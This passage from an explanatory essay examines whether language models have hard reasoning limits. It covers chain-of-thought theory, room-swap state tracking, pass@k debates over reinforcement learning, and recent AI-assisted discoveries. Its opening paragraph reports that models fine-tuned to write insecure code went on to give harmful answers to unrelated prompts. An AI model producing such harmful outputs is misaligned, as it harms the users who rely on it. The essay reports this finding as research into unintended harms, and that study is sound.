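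Harmful behaviour can also spread in ways that developers didn't intend. Berti and colleagues describe an experiment in which Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code. The model then gave harmful responses to unrelated prompts about 20% of the time, and GPT-4.1 did so about 50% of the time. This shows that unforeseen harm doesn't require an independent ability to reason. It doesn't contradict the argument's conclusion, because fine-tuning, rather than scale alone, changed how the models tended to behave and didn't give them a new ability.

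The argument also leaves out many of the systems that matter most for safety. Bonial and colleagues restrict their claims to text-only models and exclude agents, models with tools, and hybrids that combine a language model with other software. They do so because memory, feedback and explicit computation can substantially change what a model can do.

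## Do the proposed limits hold for models trained to reason?

Most of the mechanistic evidence comes from base models that answer in one pass, without writing intermediate steps. Models trained to reason write these steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers also train them with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training makes what it wrote in successful attempts more likely.

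Writing out steps lets a model do more computation on a problem. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable.

### The limit on answering at once

Suppose that five people start in rooms 1 to 5 and then swap rooms:

| Event | Who is in rooms 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| Start | Ann, Ben, Cal, Dee, Eve |
| Ann and Ben swap | Ben, Ann, Cal, Dee, Eve |
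| Ben and Cal swap | Cal, Ann, Ben, Dee, Eve |
| Ann and Dee swap | Cal, Dee, Ben, Ann, Eve |
| Cal and Eve swap | Eve, Dee, Ben, Ann, Cal |

The order of the swaps matters. The same four swaps in reverse would end with Dee, Cal, Eve, Ben, Ann. A model that only counts how often each person moved will therefore get the answer wrong.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, explain why long lists of this kind are hard for a transformer. It has a fixed number of layers, each of which processes all positions in parallel, so a longer prompt gives every layer more to process but doesn't add layers. Earlier proofs show that transformers that answer immediately can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. Circuits of simple logic gates can solve these problems with a fixed depth and a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with the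 length of the input.

Tracking swaps among five items is one of the hardest problems in NC¹, a class that contains TC⁰ and allows circuit depth to grow with the logarithm of the input's length. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, as complexity theorists generally assume, no single transformer can immediately give the correct answer for lists of every length. But nobody has proved that they differ. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) note in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that it is not even known whether TC⁰ contains every problem that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time.

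A deep enough model can still handle lists up to some length. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained language models to track shuffles, then used activation patching and small decoders to find out how they did it. The models combined neighbouring shuffles in groups. For the four swaps above, this would mean:

1. An early layer works out that the first two swaps together put Ann in Ben's old room, Ben in Cal's and Cal in Ann's. At the same time, it works out that the last two swaps exchange Ann with Dee and Cal with Eve.
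2. A later layer combines these two results into the final arrangement.

Each extra layer doubles the number of swaps the model can handle, so 1,000 swaps need about 10 layers. Wei and colleagues' suggestion that a problem might need one layer per sequential step is therefore too pessimistic when a model can combine steps in groups.

Some of the models also used a shortcut of first working out whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half of the 120 possible arrangements. This sometimes made them less accurate on long lists. The method a model learned varied a lot between training runs. Li and colleagues found no evidence that any model updated the arrangement one swap at a time from layer to layer.

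### What written steps add

A model that writes down the arrangement after every swap never has to combine more than one swap with the latest arrangement. Each written line goes back into the model as input, so the number of consecutive operations is no longer limited by the number of layers. Merrill and Sabharwal calculated how much this helps for an input of length n:

| Number of written steps | What a transformer can solve |
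|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log n | Little or nothing more |
| Proportional to n | Every problem that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve, including the room swaps |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time |

The positive results assume an idealised form of attention and a slightly modified transformer. They show that suitable weights exist but don't show that training will find them.

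Small models do learn to use written steps. Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues (2024), in *Iteration Head*, describe a two-layer circuit for this. In the room example, a model about to write the third new arrangement would use it like this:

1. A head in the first layer finds the marker at the end of the list of swaps. From the distance to that marker, the first feed-forward layer works out that the third swap is next.
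2. A head in the second layer attends to the third swap and copies it to the current position.
3. The second feed-forward layer combines the swap with the latest arrangement and produces the next one.

The researchers found these attention patterns in a transformer that had to say, after each digit in a string of 0s and 1s, whether the sum so far was odd or even. The attention heads do the same job whatever rule the model uses to update its answer. After training a model only to copy strings, the researchers retrained just its second feed-forward layer on the odd-or-even task, and the model reached 100% accuracy. Copying had therefore taught the model, in part, a general way of working through a list.

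*Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025) studied a harder task with 60 possible arrangements of five items. Late feed-forward layers did most of the work of updating the arrangement, and in one of them the researchers could match 90% of the neurons to particular arrangements. The model also handled mixtures of shuffles that it had not seen together in training. Both studies trained small transformers on the correct written steps, so they show how a transformer can use such steps but not whether a large language model uses them the same way.

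### Do language models use enough steps?

Large language models do much better when they write out intermediate steps, even on problems far too short for the theoretical limit to matter. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (Lee, 2026) tested a 27-billion-parameter model on two successive shuffles of five items. The model found the result in 3 of 100 cases when it had to answer at once, and in 96 of 100 when it wrote out its working. A model of this size should have more than enough layers for two shuffles. When answering at once, it typically just repeated the latest shuffle, so it failed because of what it had learned to do, not because of a limit in its architecture.

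Lee also tested frontier models without tools on lists of 1,000 room swaps. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol got all five lists right, while GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna got none. Sonnet wrote about 3,100 tokens for 100 swaps and 27,700 for 1,000, or roughly 30 tokens per swap. This fits the theory, in which the number of steps has to grow in proportion to the list's length.

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (Petty, Merrill and Sabharwal, 2026) found a clearer weakness. Its problems involve programs that assign, increase or swap the values of variables. Four frontier models did well when the program only gave variables new values. When variables changed by amounts that depended on their current values, or swapped values with each other, accuracy fell to chance at input lengths between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens.

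Some failures of this kind come from limits on output. When Lee ran problems from the same benchmark, Opus 5.5 solved all 17 problems it finished in one test and failed the 13 where it ran out of tokens. But GPT-6 Sol rarely ran out and still solved at most 1 of 30 problems in each of two tests. It solved at most 4 with four times the token allowance and a higher effort setting, and 25 and 27 when it could write and run a program. The model could evidently work out a correct procedure but didn't carry it out reliably in its own text, so a test without tools would greatly underestimate what it can do with them.

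### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

The usual way to test this is to give the base model many attempts at each problem. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose that half the problems in a test are easy and half are hard. The base model solves an easy one in 30% of attempts and a hard one in 1%. After reinforcement learning, the model solves easy ones in 90% of attempts but never solves a hard one. Averaged over the whole test:

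| Attempts per problem | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.5% | 45% |
| 10 | 53% | 50% |
| 100 | 82% | 50% |

With one attempt, the trained model looks far more capable. With 100, the base model solves more of the test.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue and colleagues report this kind of reversal in real models. On tests of mathematics, coding and visual reasoning, models trained with reinforcement learning did better with one attempt, but their base models did better with many attempts. The base models could already produce the lines of reasoning that the trained models used. Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model sets the limit on what reinforcement learning can achieve. Distillation, which trains a model on the output of a stronger one, could go beyond that limit.

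A high pass@k doesn't always mean the base model can reason its way to the answer. If answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, random guessing gives a pass@1,000 of 63%. The comparison of reasoning paths partly addresses this objection, because it covers how the models got their answers.

The larger difficulty is deciding when an ability counts as already present. A language model gives almost any text some probability. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the solution about once in a million attempts. If reinforcement learning raises the success rate per step to 95%, the model will complete it 36% of the time. The base model could already do every step, but a user would reasonably say that only the trained model can solve the problem.

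Other researchers argue that reinforcement learning can go further if training is longer or better designed. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for over 2,000 steps on varied tasks. They reported that it could solve some problems that the starting model could not, no matter how many attempts it had. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), Yuan, Chen and colleagues taught a model individual string operations, then used reinforcement learning on problems that combined two of them. The model learned to combine more than two. Ordinary next-token training on the same data did not produce this result. The model already knew each operation, but it gained a new ability to combine them, which compound tasks require.

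A model that never solves a problem gets no reward to learn from. A model that solves it once in a million attempts has only about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in 100,000 attempts. One remedy is a curriculum, which orders the training problems so that practice on some prepares the model for others. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that this can extend a model's reasoning beyond that of its base model. A limit found with one training method may therefore not apply to another.

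### Learning when to use a skill

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, looked inside the models instead of counting successes. They compared nine reasoning models with their base models and asked how much of the difference they could recreate by steering the base model:

1. Sort the sentences in the reasoning model's working into 5 to 15 types, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal.
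2. For each type, find a vector that pushes the base model towards that behaviour when added to its activations.
3. Let the base model solve a problem. Wherever the two models would write different tokens, use the reasoning model's activations to choose which vector to add.

They then measured how much of the accuracy gap between the base model and the reasoning model this hybrid closed. For example, if the base model scored 40%, the reasoning model 80% and the hybrid 70%, the hybrid would have closed 75% of the gap.

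The hybrid recovered about 76% of the gap on average for four models trained purely with reinforcement learning, while steering only about 5–12% of tokens. It recovered 11% for four distilled models. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning skills it already has, while distillation adds new ones. Their conclusion agrees with Yue and colleagues' account but rests on a different kind of evidence.

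The hybrid still relies on the reasoning model to determine when to steer, so the experiment doesn't show that the base model could have solved the problems alone. Most of mathematical skill may be knowing when to check a result or change approach. The four models trained with reinforcement learning also came from a single family, and the tests were school and competition problems. Longer training on harder problems might produce skills that the base model lacks.

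### Knowledge that a model can't yet use in context

Further training can also let a model use stored facts in a new way. In *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers*, Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2026) studied prompts like "Niagara Falls, Canada. Colosseum, Italy. Parthenon,". As in the earlier prompts about capitals, the model has to recall the answer, "Greece", from its weights.

The researchers trained a two-layer transformer on artificial text about 256 subjects, each with eight kinds of fact. Each passage covered one subject, and the wording before a fact indicated its kind, much as "is located in" indicates a place. The model learned the facts, but its accuracy on prompts made up of examples was close to zero. They then fine-tuned it on such prompts using half of the subjects. The model learned to answer for the other half too, although fine-tuning had not included them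 as subjects.

It worked even when the fine-tuning prompts had a different format from the test, with a few filler tokens between each subject and its fact. The model formed vectors that encoded the kind of fact, and inserting a different vector could change the kind of fact the model gave. These vectors resemble the task vectors in language models.

In a simplified one-layer version, the researchers could trace what fine-tuning changed. One head finds the subject, the Parthenon, and suppresses facts that don't belong to it. Another head favours every fact of the right kind. Before fine-tuning, this second head depends on a word that names the kind of fact, but afterwards it can attend to "Canada" and "Italy" in the examples and favour all countries. "Greece" is the only answer both heads allow.

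For this small model, the result contradicts the idea that tuning only makes examples in the prompt unnecessary, since the model couldn't use examples until it was tuned. Fine-tuning added no facts about the held-out subjects but let the model retrieve those it had already learned. A base model's failure on a few-shot test can therefore be a poor guide to what modest further training will produce. The result doesn't show that language models have the same gap after pretraining. The artificial passages never compared subjects, whereas ordinary text is full of parallel phrases that do, and base language models can already name capitals from examples.

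### What recent discoveries rule out

By 2026, models were solving problems whose answers nobody knew. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures meant to resist quantum computers. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs to find the attack, which effectively halves HAWK's key strength. In November 2026, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture with consequences for how prime numbers are distributed.

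These results rule out the strongest version of the limit, that a model can only reproduce solutions in its training data. They also weaken Bonial and colleagues' argument that the person who writes the prompt has already found the general rule. A researcher can choose the problem and guide the work, but no one could have given the model worked examples of a proof that didn't yet exist.

The theorem about answering at once still holds, because it doesn't cover a model that works for 60 hours. Context-directed extrapolation also still holds, since Bonial and colleagues exclude agents and models with tools. They could argue that each step in a new proof may be a familiar kind of move, but human mathematicians also build new proofs largely from known techniques. If a long series of familiar steps can settle a famous open problem, we can infer little about what a model can eventually achieve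 from a limit on what it can do in one step.

The discoveries also don't settle the dispute over reinforcement learning. When answers are easy to check, search can reliably find a correct one even if the model rarely produces it. If one attempt in 10,000 produces a valid proof, 30,000 independent attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one, and a proof checker can pick it out. Pass@k for a very large k is then a practical measure of ability. To find out how much reinforcement learning contributed, researchers would have to give the base model the same tools, time and checks.

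Reinforcement learning also makes it harder to say what a model's training data are. Bonial and colleagues count what a model learns after pretraining among the "priors" from which it extrapolates. But in reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own successful attempts, which may contain solutions that no person has written. The problems developers can set and the answers they can check then partly determine what it can learn, along with its pretraining text.
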